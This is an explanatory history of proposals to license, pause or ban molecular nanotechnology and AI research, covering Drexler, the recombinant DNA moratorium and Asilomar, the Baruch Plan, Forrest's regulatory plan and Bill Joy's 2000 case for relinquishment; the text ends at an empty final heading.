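# Proposals to restrict nanotechnology and AI research, 1986 to 2026: what they said and what became of them

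## What it means to restrict a technology, and the precedents that proposals cite

Since 1986, engineers, campaigners, scholars and, more recently, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed limits on research into advanced AI and nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Some wanted researchers to get a licence first, some wanted a pause, and others wanted whole lines of work given up or banned. The debate began when the American engineer K. Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about molecular machines that could copy themselves and how societies should prepare for them. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the debate to a much wider public with his essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), which argued for giving up research that he judged too dangerous. From 2023,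 most calls for a pause or ban were about AI.

### Forms of restriction

The mildest restriction is the self-imposed guideline, a rule that people in a field write for themselves and follow voluntarily. In 1975, for example, molecular biologists advised one another not to eat, drink or smoke in laboratories where they spliced genes.

Under licensing, nobody may start an activity without permission from an authority, which can refuse that permission or withdraw it later. For example, the operator of a nuclear power station needs a licence before starting the reactor. A moratorium is a halt meant to last until a stated time or until a stated condition is met, as when a government closes a fishing ground until the cod recover.

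Relinquishment means giving up a technology or a line of research as too dangerous, with no plan to resume. One party can do it alone, as the United States did when it gave up biological weapons in 1969. A prohibition by treaty, such as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, binds only the states that join, and each of them must control its own laboratories and companies.

The borders between these forms are soft. A moratorium whose end condition nobody can meet is a ban in practice, and a guideline works much like a licence once a funding agency makes it a condition of every grant. The label on a proposal therefore says little about how strict it is. Its terms matter more, and they come down to six questions:

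1. Which work does the restriction cover?
2. Whom does it bind?
3. What triggers it: a date, an accident, a measured level of capability?
4. How can others verify that people are keeping it?
5. How do authorities or peers enforce it against someone who breaks it?
6. When does it end, and who decides?

### Molecular nanotechnology and the doubling sum

"Nanotechnology" can refer to nanomaterials or to molecular nanotechnology. Nanomaterials, such as carbon nanotubes, are ordinary substances made with structures of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), and companies already sell them in many products. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way to build products atom by atom with programmable molecular machines, and it does not yet exist.

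The American grant-maker Open Philanthropy examined atomically precise manufacturing, a later and more detailed version of Drexler's idea, as a possible cause of global catastrophe. It found no scientific consensus that such manufacturing is feasible even in principle, and it knew of no argument that other kinds of nanotechnology could cause a catastrophe on that scale. Those other kinds received nearly all the funding. The US federal budget for 2015 gave more than $1.5 billion to nanotechnology, with no focused effort towards atomically precise manufacturing. A halt to "nanotechnology" at that date would have stopped a great deal of materials research but almost no work in the field that caused the alarm.

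Drexler warned about two kinds of machine, assemblers and replicators. An assembler is a hypothetical molecular machine that builds structures to atomic specification under program control. In Drexler's sketch, it is a box of about a million atoms with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads a tape of instructions, conveyors bring in molecules, and the arm bonds them into place. An assembler cannot copy itself unaided. A replicator is a machine or organism that can copy itself, such as a bacterium. Drexler's design for a replicator combines assemblers with machinery for processing raw chemicals, a small computer, and a tape with instructions for building the whole set, including the tape itself.

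Drexler wrote that, with the right design, an assembler system and a replicator would differ only in their programming. This would make it difficult to permit the first and forbid the second, because the hardware could look identical and an inspector would have to read the programming to tell them apart.

Drexler's calculation of how fast replicators could multiply made replication frightening. He assumed a replicator of a billion atoms, which was generous because his list of parts came to less than 150 million. At a million atoms per second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, a little under 17 minutes, which is about what a bacterium needs in good conditions. Because every copy also builds copies, the population would double every 1,000 seconds and reach 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, after ten hours (36,000 seconds). If only the original built copies, it would make 36 in that time.

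If all the atoms are carbon, those 69 billion machines together weigh about 1.4 milligrams, and nobody would notice them. But on Drexler's figures, the colony weighs a ton in less than a day and more than the Earth in less than two days.

Drexler pictured his replicator in a bottle of chemicals, and he noted that the chemicals would run out long before the replicators reached the projected total. The danger therefore depends largely on whether a replicator could live on what it finds outside the bottle, as well as on how fast it doubles. In the gray goo scenario, escaped replicators can do this, and they consume the biosphere to make more of themselves. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey of such devices, preferred the term "global ecophagy". They quoted Drexler's 1986 warning that tough artificial "bacteria" could "reduce the biosphere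 to dust in a matter of days".

Joy thought robots, engineered organisms and nanobots differed from earlier weapons because they could copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. This matters for verification because a rule that stops most misuse of an ordinary weapon prevents most of the harm, but a single replicator that inspectors miss might be enough to cause the harm the rule was meant to prevent.

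Drexler later played down the scenario. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a news item about one of his papers, reported his view that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. He also told Open Philanthropy that gray goo could not arise by accident, because someone would have to design it deliberately.

### Recombinant DNA: from moratorium to guidelines

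People who propose restrictions on a technology that does not exist yet have to argue from other cases. One comes from biology, where scientists stopped first and wrote the rules afterwards. In the early 1970s researchers learned to cut DNA from different organisms and join the pieces into recombinant DNA. They usually grew the result in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, and some worried that an altered strain might carry antibiotic resistance or tumour genes out of the laboratory.

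In July 1974 eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), a letter in the journal *Science*. They asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They said researchers could go on with experiments on other animal DNA but should weigh them carefully.

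The letter proposed an unusually well-specified moratorium. Its signatories named the work to be stopped, addressed everyone in the field, and asked that the moratorium last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. They also asked for an international meeting early the next year, but proposed no means of verification or enforcement. They conceded that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and many colleagues protested.

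Even so, scientists everywhere observed the halt, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It was easier to observe because the technique was new, the letter mentioned only "several groups" planning to extend it, and the promised meeting was seven months away.

That meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with about 150 scientists, some lawyers and 16 journalists. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that participants agreed most of the work should proceed, with containment matched to the estimated risk. The four levels of containment ranged from little more than lab coats and prompt disinfection to air locks, filtered exhaust air and a shower on the way out. Researchers were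 also to use weakened bacteria that could hardly multiply outside the laboratory. For the time being, they were not to clone DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, clone toxin genes, or grow more than ten litres of any culture able to make harmful products.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, issued detailed guidelines based on these principles on 23 June 1976. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, wanted guidelines rather than a statute, partly because an agency can revise guidelines quickly as knowledge grows. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that the body funding the research should not also regulate it. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, but none passed, as the National Library of Medicine recounts in *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

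NIH enforced the rules through its power to withhold grants from anyone who ignored them. Accounts differ on whether private firms, which took no grants, had to comply. The National Library of Medicine says federal agencies used their regulatory powers to make the few private laboratories comply. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) describes private compliance as voluntary.

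In January 1979 NIH eased the containment requirements for work with *E. coli* and passed much of the enforcement to the researchers' institutions. No such experiment had done any harm by then. The microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall judge that the fears voiced at Asilomar "appear to have been greatly overstated", but they still call the episode a remarkable success.

Both judgements can be right, but the clean safety record is weak evidence that the precautions prevented anything, because harmless experiments would have produced the same record. The case does show that a restriction can be relaxed in response to evidence when somebody has the job of revising it. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation that promotes molecular nanotechnology, later used the NIH guidelines as an example for its own. The parallel is imperfect because nobody has an assembler to test, whereas biologists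 in 1975 could test weakened bacteria and learn how dangerous they were.

The guidelines are still in force, but in August 2026 the agency published a draft biosafety policy that would replace them, according to NIH's *Request for Comment*. NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026) gives 19 October as the last day for comments. The federal government still restricts biology mainly through funding. A government-wide policy of July 2026 bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which includes experiments that make a biological agent more harmful. Violators may lose their grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years, according to Mondaq's legal briefing *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*.

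### The Baruch Plan

Funding conditions apply only to people who want the funder's money. Rival states cannot use them to restrict each other, and the first attempt after the Second World War to restrict a dangerous technology worldwide failed.

In March 1946 the US State Department published a plan for the international control of atomic energy. A board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, wrote it for a committee led by Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state. The consultants doubted that inspectors could enforce a mere promise not to build bombs, because power and weapons programs use the same uranium and many of the same facilities. They proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and thorium and run the plants that produced bomb material, while nations kept only the safer uses. This would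 make verification much simpler, because an inspector who found a national uranium-enrichment plant would not have to determine its purpose to know it was a violation.

Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the American proposal to the United Nations that June, added penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and existing stocks destroyed first, and it would not surrender its veto. The plan had an answer to nearly all six questions, but governments never adopted it. Neither side would accept being vulnerable during the transition. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

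### Biological weapons

The United States gave up biological weapons before there was a treaty banning their development. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced them and confined the country's biological programme to defensive research. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar. Its members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological and toxin weapons. Imperiale and Casadevall counted 188 member states in 2025 and only five states that had neither signed nor ratified the convention. In 2000 Joy cited the renunciation of these weapons as a precedent for relinquishment.

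The Convention does not address the fourth question, though, because it has no provisions for verification. Imperiale and Casadevall attribute this partly to biological weapons programmes being harder to identify than nuclear ones. They also note that in fifty years there has been no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent. But the Convention also forbids possession, and its record there is much worse. The Soviet Union joined the treaty but secretly continued a large offensive programme in breach of it, as the Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

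## Drexler's argument against suppression and the first plan for regulation, 1986 to 1991

Six years before Yeltsin's admission, Drexler expected a treaty against molecular nanotechnology to fail in much the same way, with some government breaking it in laboratories that inspectors would never find. He made the same argument about advanced AI in *Engines of Creation*. He expected each technology to speed up the other, because automated engineering systems would help people design assemblers, and assemblers could build far more powerful computers. Either could also give a state a sudden military advantage.

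Much of Drexler's argument depends on what he called the "leading force", whoever is ahead in developing assemblers. He assumed this would be an organisation controlled by one government or a group of allied ones. When he considered a way of stopping research, he therefore asked who would be ahead afterwards, as well as how dangerous the research was.

### Four ways to stop research

Drexler thought that individual researchers would change nothing by refusing to do work that leads to dangerous capabilities, because somebody else would do it.

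Drexler used the term "local suppression" for laws against certain kinds of research that cover anything less than the whole world, even an entire military alliance. Campaigners could lobby for such laws, but they could win them only where the public has some power over the government. If they won in every democracy, they would stop the research there and leave a more repressive state in the lead, which by his reasoning would be worse than winning no bans at all.

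Drexler accepted that there was a reasonable case for giving up nuclear weapons unilaterally. A state can't use a nuclear bomb to govern the survivors of a city it has destroyed, so a disarmed population might still resist an occupier. But he thought a state with replicators and AI could watch, control or kill a whole population, and that neither armed nor nonviolent resistance would work. He also thought campaigns for local bans would alienate worried researchers who ought to be allies. He still expected such campaigns to be popular, because stopping a local polluter does reduce local pollution.

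Drexler found a verifiable worldwide ban more promising, and thought a similar approach might have a chance with nuclear weapons. He raised two objections to such a ban on nanotechnology and AI.

One of Drexler's arguments against suppression was that no natural line separates permitted from forbidden research. Nuclear weapons require certain isotopes of rare metals, which sets work on them apart from other activities. But biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, as ordinary computing does to AI. A biochemist who learns to design proteins that fold predictably may be looking for a better drug, but Drexler expected the same skill to produce the first molecular machines. Negotiators would have to pick a stopping point along that path, and every step they gave up would have medical, military or commercial value.

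Drexler's other objection was that inspectors could not find the forbidden work. Reactors and weapons systems are fairly large, so even imperfect inspections can limit how strong a secret force might be. But a dangerous replicator would be microscopic, and AI software has no physical bulk. He doubted that anyone could be sure, in the long run, that no hacker in a basement was close to a breakthrough. He judged a worldwide ban "almost impossible" to negotiate and enforce.

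The remaining possibility was to suppress research by force. Because of the inspection problem, military threats would not be enough, so one power would have to conquer and occupy rivals that had nuclear weapons. In a note, Drexler considered an occupation that controlled only research laboratories, and decided that it would take about as much coercion as conquest. The conqueror would then have to suppress its own research and watch the whole world for ever. If it ever failed, the threat would emerge in a world where the ban had prevented open work on defences.

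Drexler still saw a role for activists and wanted "selective, intelligently targeted delay" to postpone particular threats until people were ready for them. He did not say which threats to delay, for how long, or who would decide. This is a serious gap, because a law that delays research in the democracies is a local restriction. It differs from the laws he rejected only if the democracies are far enough ahead to delay without losing their lead.

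### A lead, sealed laboratories and active shields

Drexler also rejected a secret race to build assemblers first, since the Soviet Union would probably learn of it and might attack while it still could. He thought a balance of power was no safer, because with fast replicators a one-day lag could be fatal. He considered joint development with the Soviet Union and pointed out that verifying an arms agreement would require inspection as intimate as any joint project. But a joint project could leave both sides with terrible weapons and no defence.

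Drexler proposed that the democracies keep a lead comfortable enough to let them be careful. They would work through institutions as open as possible and invite the Soviet Union to take part. They would use the lead to gain time, partly by controlling which assemblers people could get.

Most people would get limited assemblers, which make only what their programs allow. One might make houses and another toothbrushes, and nobody could reprogram them without special assembler-built tools. None would make dangerous replicators. If people could get cheap goods this way, they would have less reason to steal or develop a general-purpose assembler.

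Scientists and engineers would still need assemblers they could program freely, so Drexler imagined the sealed assembler laboratory, a computer accessory the size of a thumb. The user moves a simulated arm on a screen with a joystick, and the laboratory's computer makes a real arm copy the movements on molecules. The arm works in a space no wider than a human hair, which still has room for millions of assemblers. Sensors, an explosive charge, a thick shell of diamond composite and more sensors surround this space. If anyone punctures a sensor layer, the charge heats the contents almost to the temperature of the sun's surface, and the diamond shell contains the blast.

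Only information could leave the sealed laboratory. A user who designed something useful would submit the design to a public safety review, and limited assemblers outside the laboratory could then build it.

Drexler acknowledged a flaw in this arrangement in his notes. A user might design a machine that makes assemblers and that people could build without already having an assembler. The diamond shell would not contain the design, which would leave as information. He also thought that locking away the records of how the leading force built its first assemblers would only work temporarily, because others could rediscover the methods.

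For permanent protection, Drexler relied on active shields, automated defences that would work somewhat like an immune system, with nanomachines that find and destroy dangerous replicators. Engineers and hobbyists would develop the shields through contests inside sealed laboratories, some designing attackers and others defenders. Successful designs would go on to trials in Earthlike environments in space.

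Drexler wanted shields to be useless for attack. His example from conventional warfare was an orbiting system that fires only at massed flights of missiles and cannot distinguish one side's missiles from another's. Rivals would need to confirm such limits without learning how to build the system, so he separated four kinds of knowledge: what a device cannot do, what it can do, what it is, and how to make it. Someone who picks up a plastic box, for example, can soon tell that it does not fly or shoot bullets. A demonstration might show that it is a cordless telephone, but the person would still not know how to make one.

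### How well the argument holds

Some of this reasoning reflected the Cold War, since in 1986 the Soviet Union was the obvious candidate to take over any lead the democracies gave up. In 1991, the year the Soviet Union broke up, Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit published *Unbounding the Future*, a book for general readers that the Foresight Institute keeps online. They wrote that the end of the Cold War gave more hope of avoiding an arms race in nanotechnology, but they still opposed attempts to stop research. In one of the book's scenarios, Japan is ahead, a hostile Europe is behind it and the United States is catching up, and all sides have secret military programmes.

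They also put more weight on a campaign's domestic effects. A moderately successful campaign would push research out of universities and into corporate and military laboratories. A more successful one would push it into classified programmes, even in well-meaning countries, because each government would fear that another might develop the technology first. This secrecy would make international cooperation much harder.

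So the argument against local bans depends on there being a rival that can develop the technology and might misuse it, but that rival need not be the Soviet Union. If the only rival is a friendly democracy, a country that bans the research risks losing an industry rather than its freedom. The objections to a treaty hardly depend on the Cold War, because biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps and replicators are small under any government.

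Drexler also assumed that competition would drive capable states to develop assemblers, but there is little sign of this so far. Open Philanthropy found that the US government was making no focused effort to do so in 2015, although no ban prevented one. Governments may have doubted that assemblers would work, as the chemist Richard Smalley did in a dispute with Drexler, so their inaction is weak evidence about how they would treat a technology that clearly worked.

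The plan also conflicts with itself. Drexler expected the first assemblers to give the leading force a temporary but overwhelming military advantage. He wrote that if the leading force doubted it would win an arms race, it would probably use that advantage to stop opponents from catching up. Active shields would then have to deal only with whatever people could build in secret, which makes the shields look much more feasible. But stopping opponents this way is close to the suppression by force that Drexler rejected, and it is hard to see how the democracies could do it while following his advice not to threaten any government's control of its own territory.

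The arms-control researcher Mark Gubrud doubted that such a period would stay peaceful. In a paper in the Foresight Institute's archives, he argued that new weapons would alarm the states that were falling behind, and that the crisis would probably end in large-scale rearmament and war before the technology levelled off. He considered verified arms control as a way to keep the peace, but thought it would take unprecedented cooperation and restraint. He shared some of Drexler's pessimism about treaties, but not his confidence in a lead.

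The objection about inspection has weakened a little since 1986 because Drexler changed his design. According to the Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, he and others concluded that microscopic replicating assemblers were far from the most efficient way to build things. He later proposed a desktop machine, about the size of a microwave oven, that would take in pure industrial chemicals. Inspectors could find this machine more easily than a replicator, and they could also watch who buys the chemicals. But it would still be much easier to hide than a reactor, and its owner might be able to make microscopic weapons with it.

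Whether active shields are more feasible than verification is a harder question. Drexler argued mainly by analogy with immune systems and police forces, which often hold off attackers that resemble them, partly because they fight on home ground. He admitted that such defences also fail often, and that a dangerous replicator would be far simpler to design than a shield, as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. He hoped to close the gap with automated engineering systems that could do a million years of human engineers' work in one year. This assumes that advanced AI arrives in time, that people can trust it, and that the attackers do not have it too.

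A shield would also have to find microscopic replicators wherever they were, a task Drexler thought treaty inspectors would fail at. It would have better tools than the inspectors because it would consist of nanomachines. But nobody could build it before assemblers existed, so it could not protect anyone from the first ones. Joy later objected that a shield might attack the biosphere, much as an immune system sometimes attacks the body.

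None of this shows that shields are the easier option. Drexler's case is stronger if it is limited to the claim that someone would probably evade a worldwide ban sooner or later, and that people would then want a defence the ban had kept them from developing.

By 1990 Drexler had moved further from favouring delay. In an afterword to the book, he played down runaway accidents, which he compared to a car refuelling itself from tree sap, and called deliberate abuse the enormous problem. He also wanted serious development to start soon, because he thought serious public debate would start only when the work did. Starting early would mean working with poorer tools, so progress would be slower and leave more time for debate. The argument is clever, but early work would also improve the tools, and Drexler did not show that slower progress would gain more time than the early start lost.

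### Forrest's plan for a regulator

Drexler had described technical safeguards in detail but said little about the agency that would oversee them. David Forrest, who took part in discussions of MIT's Nanotechnology Study Group, worked out a plan for such an agency in *Regulating Nanotechnology Development* (1989), a paper for a course on law, technology and public policy. In their history of proposed safeguards, Freitas and Merkle list it immediately after Drexler's book.

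Forrest credited Drexler with his general case against blocking research. He thought it unlikely that all nations would agree to a ban, and nearly impossible to verify one if they did, because researchers could hide the work in small laboratories. He also made the problem of where to draw the line more concrete. Many sciences could contribute to an assembler, so a ban would have to cover a large fraction of research, including computational chemistry and the scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that can image single atoms with a sharp tip. At the time, people who followed the subject expected the first assembler between 2000 and 2030, and Forrest wanted most of the rules ready within ten years.

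Drexler considered leaving safety to the courts instead. Under strict liability, developers would have to pay for any damage they caused. No developer could pay for the loss of the biosphere, so in theory none should ever begin. He added that if civilisation were destroyed, nobody would be left to collect damages. Voluntary standards did not satisfy him either, because they had worked best where people understood the technology and its risks well.

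Forrest modeled his proposal on the Toxic Substances Control Act, the US law that requires companies to notify the Environmental Protection Agency before they manufacture a new chemical. He adapted its language to cover any device based on assembler technology that "may present an unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment". The rule would apply to making such a device, even in a laboratory, and to processing, selling, using or disposing of it.

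He had two kinds of machine in mind. One can significantly change the natural environment by itself, and his example was a steel-eating termite. The other can replicate in the natural environment, which here includes the inside of a human body. The definition depends on what a machine can do, so it doesn't have to mark exactly where biochemistry becomes nanotechnology. However, a regulator would have to predict how a new machine would behave before anyone had built it.

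Anyone who planned to make such a device would have to notify a new agency in advance, with civil and criminal penalties for failing to do so. The agency would sort products by what they contained:

- Products with no assemblers in them, such as a pocket supercomputer, would go to existing regulators.
- Products with assemblers that cannot replicate, such as a machine that makes only food, would get a thorough review from specialists.
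- Products with replicating assemblers would face the strictest review, and the agency might keep them off the market until safer testing was possible.

Machines that could mutate and evolve would be a special concern, because they might no longer behave as they had when the agency approved them.

Forrest wanted inspectors stationed at the most important development centres and roving inspectors for the rest. They would work in teams, earn good salaries and change posts periodically, to make corruption less likely. The agency would start with performance standards, which require a result but leave the method open. One such standard might limit an assembler to 20 generations of copies. If that means 20 doublings from one machine, it still permits about a million machines. Once engineers had tested several ways to meet the limit, the agency could require a particular design, which is easier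 to check.

Someone who would hide research from a ban could also hide it from a licensing agency. Forrest expected the penalties to make most companies and researchers comply, and he suggested that a separate national security task force might look for the others. His plan also gave people a legal way to do the work, so fewer of them would have a reason to hide it. But a hostile government would still have other reasons to hide its work, and an American agency could not inspect its laboratories. Forrest's proposal to stop American companies from escaping the rules by moving their research abroad did not address this problem.

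He was also concerned about military research at home. The defence programme could enforce its own safety standards, or a separate agency could inspect it using people with security clearances. He argued for a separate agency because, he said, the federal government had a record of regulating itself badly, including in the Defense Department's biological defence programme.

### A kitchen machine in four phases

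Forrest's controls would tighten and then loosen as engineers reached certain technical milestones. For example, a company might want to sell a kitchen machine that turns a bucket of raw material into bread, using assemblers that cannot replicate.

In Phase 1 nobody has an assembler, and the machine exists only as a design. The company can run simulations, and the government encourages its engineers to help write safety standards. Security increases as the first assembler gets closer, and the new agency must be operating before that assembler is built.

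Phase 2 begins when somebody builds an assembler, at a time when no laboratory can reliably contain one. Controls are tightest in this phase. Inspectors monitor the company's work, and guards protect its assemblers from theft. Specialists review both the bread machine and the process for making it. If that process uses replicating assemblers, those assemblers get the strictest review, and the bread machine may be delayed.

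Phase 3 begins when sealed laboratories become available. A hobbyist can design a better bread machine in one of them without an inspector present. She cannot take the machine out, so she submits the design for review. If it passes, a heavily guarded facility with an "open" assembler builds her a limited assembler, which can make as many bread machines as she can sell.

The owners of these facilities could make almost anything more cheaply than an ordinary factory, so they would have a monopoly on nearly every product. Forrest proposed to run the facilities as regulated public utilities, with a fair procedure for individuals and companies to gain access. Customers would pay for production and safety reviews. He had no firm answer for which products should go first when, for example, a bread machine competed with a medical device.

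In Phase 4, with an active shield in place, people can own assemblers outside sealed laboratories, and most of the special controls end. Customers reject bad bread machines, and courts deal with some of the harm. Safety standards remain useful because a faulty machine might still do local damage before the shield stops it, and a court would want to know whether its maker had followed the standards.

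Forrest saw that even with a working shield, people would have to choose how dense to make it. A dense shield could destroy dangerous machines before they multiplied, but it would be expensive and might involve close surveillance of people. A sparse one would cost less but allow more damage. His example of a very dense shield had several defensive machines in every cubic micron of matter on the planet, or several billion billion per cubic metre, so few societies would choose one that dense.

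Unlike many proposals, the four phases give regulators a clear condition for relaxing the rules. But the last condition depends on a shield that may never work. Without a working shield, Phase 3 would never end, and a few guarded facilities would control the manufacture of everything that people design in sealed laboratories.

### Experimental devices and approved products

*Unbounding the Future* offered a simpler version of this system in 1991. Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit divided nanomachines into experimental devices and approved products. Researchers could build almost any experimental device as long as it stayed in a sealed laboratory. Once a device passed inspection, limited assemblers could make it cheaply for everyone. Neither the approved products nor the limited assemblers could copy themselves. The book quoted the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, who thought regulators should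 concentrate on self-replication and treat other devices much like ordinary goods.

The sealed laboratory no longer had to sit on the researcher's desk. Someone in Texas could run an experiment in a laboratory in Maine, which would keep its customers' work confidential and be accountable to regulators for letting only information out. Drexler and his co-authors thought thick walls would be easy to provide at this scale. A wall one centimetre thick is 10,000 times the width of a one-micron machine, which is equivalent to a 17-kilometre wall for a person 1.7 metres tall.

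They wanted loose rules for legitimate work so that people would have little reason to break them. Someone who built a replicator outside a sealed laboratory could not then claim that this was the only way to do research, and the authorities could identify dangerous projects more easily. They expected somebody to evade the rules eventually and make new weapons, so the main purpose of regulation was to gain time to develop better defences.

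As evidence that bans would fail, they pointed out that at least eight nations could launch satellites and at least seven had detonated nuclear devices, even though countries very seldom shared these abilities. But seven countries in the 46 years since the first nuclear test is a small number, which suggests that restrictions can slow the spread of a weapon even if they cannot stop it. Drexler would presumably reply that nuclear weapons, unlike nanotechnology, need rare materials.

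The book also revealed a timing problem in Forrest's plan. Forrest wanted an agency working before the first assembler was built, because the period just afterward would be the most dangerous. Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit thought that broad international regulation would be impossible until nanotechnology existed and people could see its results. If they were right, the first assemblers would be subject to national rules at best, and a government that wanted to misuse them would write its own rules.

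## Bill Joy's case for relinquishment, 2000

Bill Joy read *Engines of Creation* in the mid-1980s and found it reassuring. He felt less pressure to solve problems himself if nanotechnology was going to solve them. He raised the ethics of the field at a nanotechnology conference in 1989, but physicists then convinced him that the technology would not work soon, if at all. He turned to software for the internet and helped develop the programming language Java.

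Joy changed his mind after two conversations. In autumn 1998 he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar and heard him argue that people would become robots or merge with them. In summer 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told Joy that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit elements, was now practical. Joy reread Drexler and found some of his safeguards naive.

That October he gave a short talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *Technology and humanity reach crossroads*, in which he warned that small groups would be able to use the new technologies. There he asked only for a discussion of what humanity wanted to become. The expanded version, *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired* magazine in April 2000, then proposed giving up research.

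### An argument by elimination

Joy described a danger, rejected several ways of living with it, and concluded that relinquishment was the only option left. He supported his account of the danger with four claims about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR), and he counted intelligent machines as part of robotics.

Joy began with self-replication. He had worked on computer networks, where a message that copies itself can at worst take down the network. He thought a self-replicating machine or organism could cause serious damage in the physical world and that nobody could recall it. He compared a robot that could copy itself to a wild species such as the rabbit when he spoke to the *Wild Duck Review*, as Walker reports in *An Interview with Bill Joy*.

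He also claimed that knowledge alone would be enough to misuse these technologies. A nuclear weapon takes rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy thought GNR weapons would need neither rare materials nor large facilities. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Much of this depended on personal computers, which he expected to become a million times as powerful by 2030. He said in Salon's *Killjoy* (2000) that people would then be able to manufacture whatever they could design. But a virus designed on a computer still has to be made, so the claim holds only if building becomes almost as easy as designing.

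Joy worried that individuals could gain the power to cause the kind of catastrophe that once took a government. In the nuclear age, he told Salon, only the Soviet and American governments had enough weapons to destroy civilisations. Suppose that each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of using them in a given year. The chance that at least one would do so would be about 0.2 per cent. If a million people had the same power, and each independently had only a one-in-a-million chance of using it, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why Joy worried more about how many people had the power than about how bad any one of them was.

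Joy's last claim was that commerce drives genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR). Governments developed most of the earlier weapons in their own laboratories, where they could keep the results secret. Companies were developing GNR for profit and had no financial reason to publicise the dangers. Joy feared that competition between them could become an arms race that would be very hard to stop.

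The same claim gave him a partial reply to Drexler, who had argued that local bans would give a hostile rival the lead. Joy wrote that this time there was no implacable enemy, and that habits, desires and the economic system were driving the work. This was reasonable in 2000, but a country that later acquired a serious rival would have Drexler's reason to continue the research.

Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Both are personal judgements that cover far more than genetics, nanotechnology and robotics.

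Joy then considered whether people could escape the danger by leaving Earth. Some had suggested colonising the galaxy with von Neumann probes, machines that copy themselves as they travel from star to star. He asked who would take responsibility for everyone left behind, and he thought the danger might follow those who left. He did not mention that anyone able to build self-replicating probes would already face the same danger they were trying to escape.

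Joy also rejected defensive shields, comparing Drexler's active shields to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a defence against Soviet missiles. The writer Arthur C. Clarke had said that costly local defences might let through only a few per cent of the missiles, but that a shield over the whole country was nonsense. With replicators, even a few per cent getting through would be far too many. Joy thought nobody could build such shields in time, and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop.

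That left relinquishment. Joy wanted to limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

Joy's argument by elimination works only if his list of options is complete and each option faces the same test. He left out licensing, although he cited Forrest's paper in a note. He used the paper only for its argument that legal liability would not work. This left government regulation, which he called "not a comforting thought". But somebody would have to enforce relinquishment too, and it is hard to see who could do that except governments.

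He also judged shields more harshly than relinquishment. He told Walker that a defence against viruses has to stop every one. But a ban on replicators would have to be almost as effective. Joy's case would have been stronger if he had claimed only that an imperfect ban was worth having. In the example above, a ban that cut the number of people with the power from a million to a thousand would reduce the yearly risk from 63 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

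### What Joy asked for

Most of the essay is about the danger, and the practical requests come in a few paragraphs near the end:

- **Inspection.** Joy wanted a verification regime similar to the one for biological weapons, but "on an unprecedented scale". It would have to work in cyberspace as well as at physical sites.
- **Protection for intellectual property.** Companies would need new legal protection before they would accept that much openness.
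- **An oath.** Scientists and engineers would adopt a strong code of conduct, resembling the Hippocratic oath, and report violations even at high personal cost.
- **Discussion.** He suggested that the American Academy take up the subject through its work with the Pugwash Conferences, meetings on arms control that began in 1957. He thought those had started about 15 years too late.
- **Practice on older weapons.** Abolishing nuclear weapons could help build a habit of relinquishment. He added that cutting them to about 100 worldwide would be easier and would remove the threat of extinction.

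Joy mentioned both the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Only the chemical treaty has inspectors, so the biological treaty was a poor model for inspection.

Like Drexler, Joy recognised that inspectors would find it harder to tell forbidden work from permitted work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics than in nuclear technology. An inspector looking for work to make a virus more dangerous might have to read a vaccine company's files, because both projects could use the same genetic data. Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. He called the problem difficult "but not an unsolvable one", though he gave no example of an inspection that would work.

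To protect companies, Joy suggested to Salon that a firm studying a virus to find a cure might receive an unpublished patent. The firm would keep its rights, and the public would not learn the dangerous details. But competitors can't avoid infringing a patent they aren't allowed to read. Joy recognized this problem, compared the arrangement to Kafka, and said it might make things worse.

### What the essay leaves open

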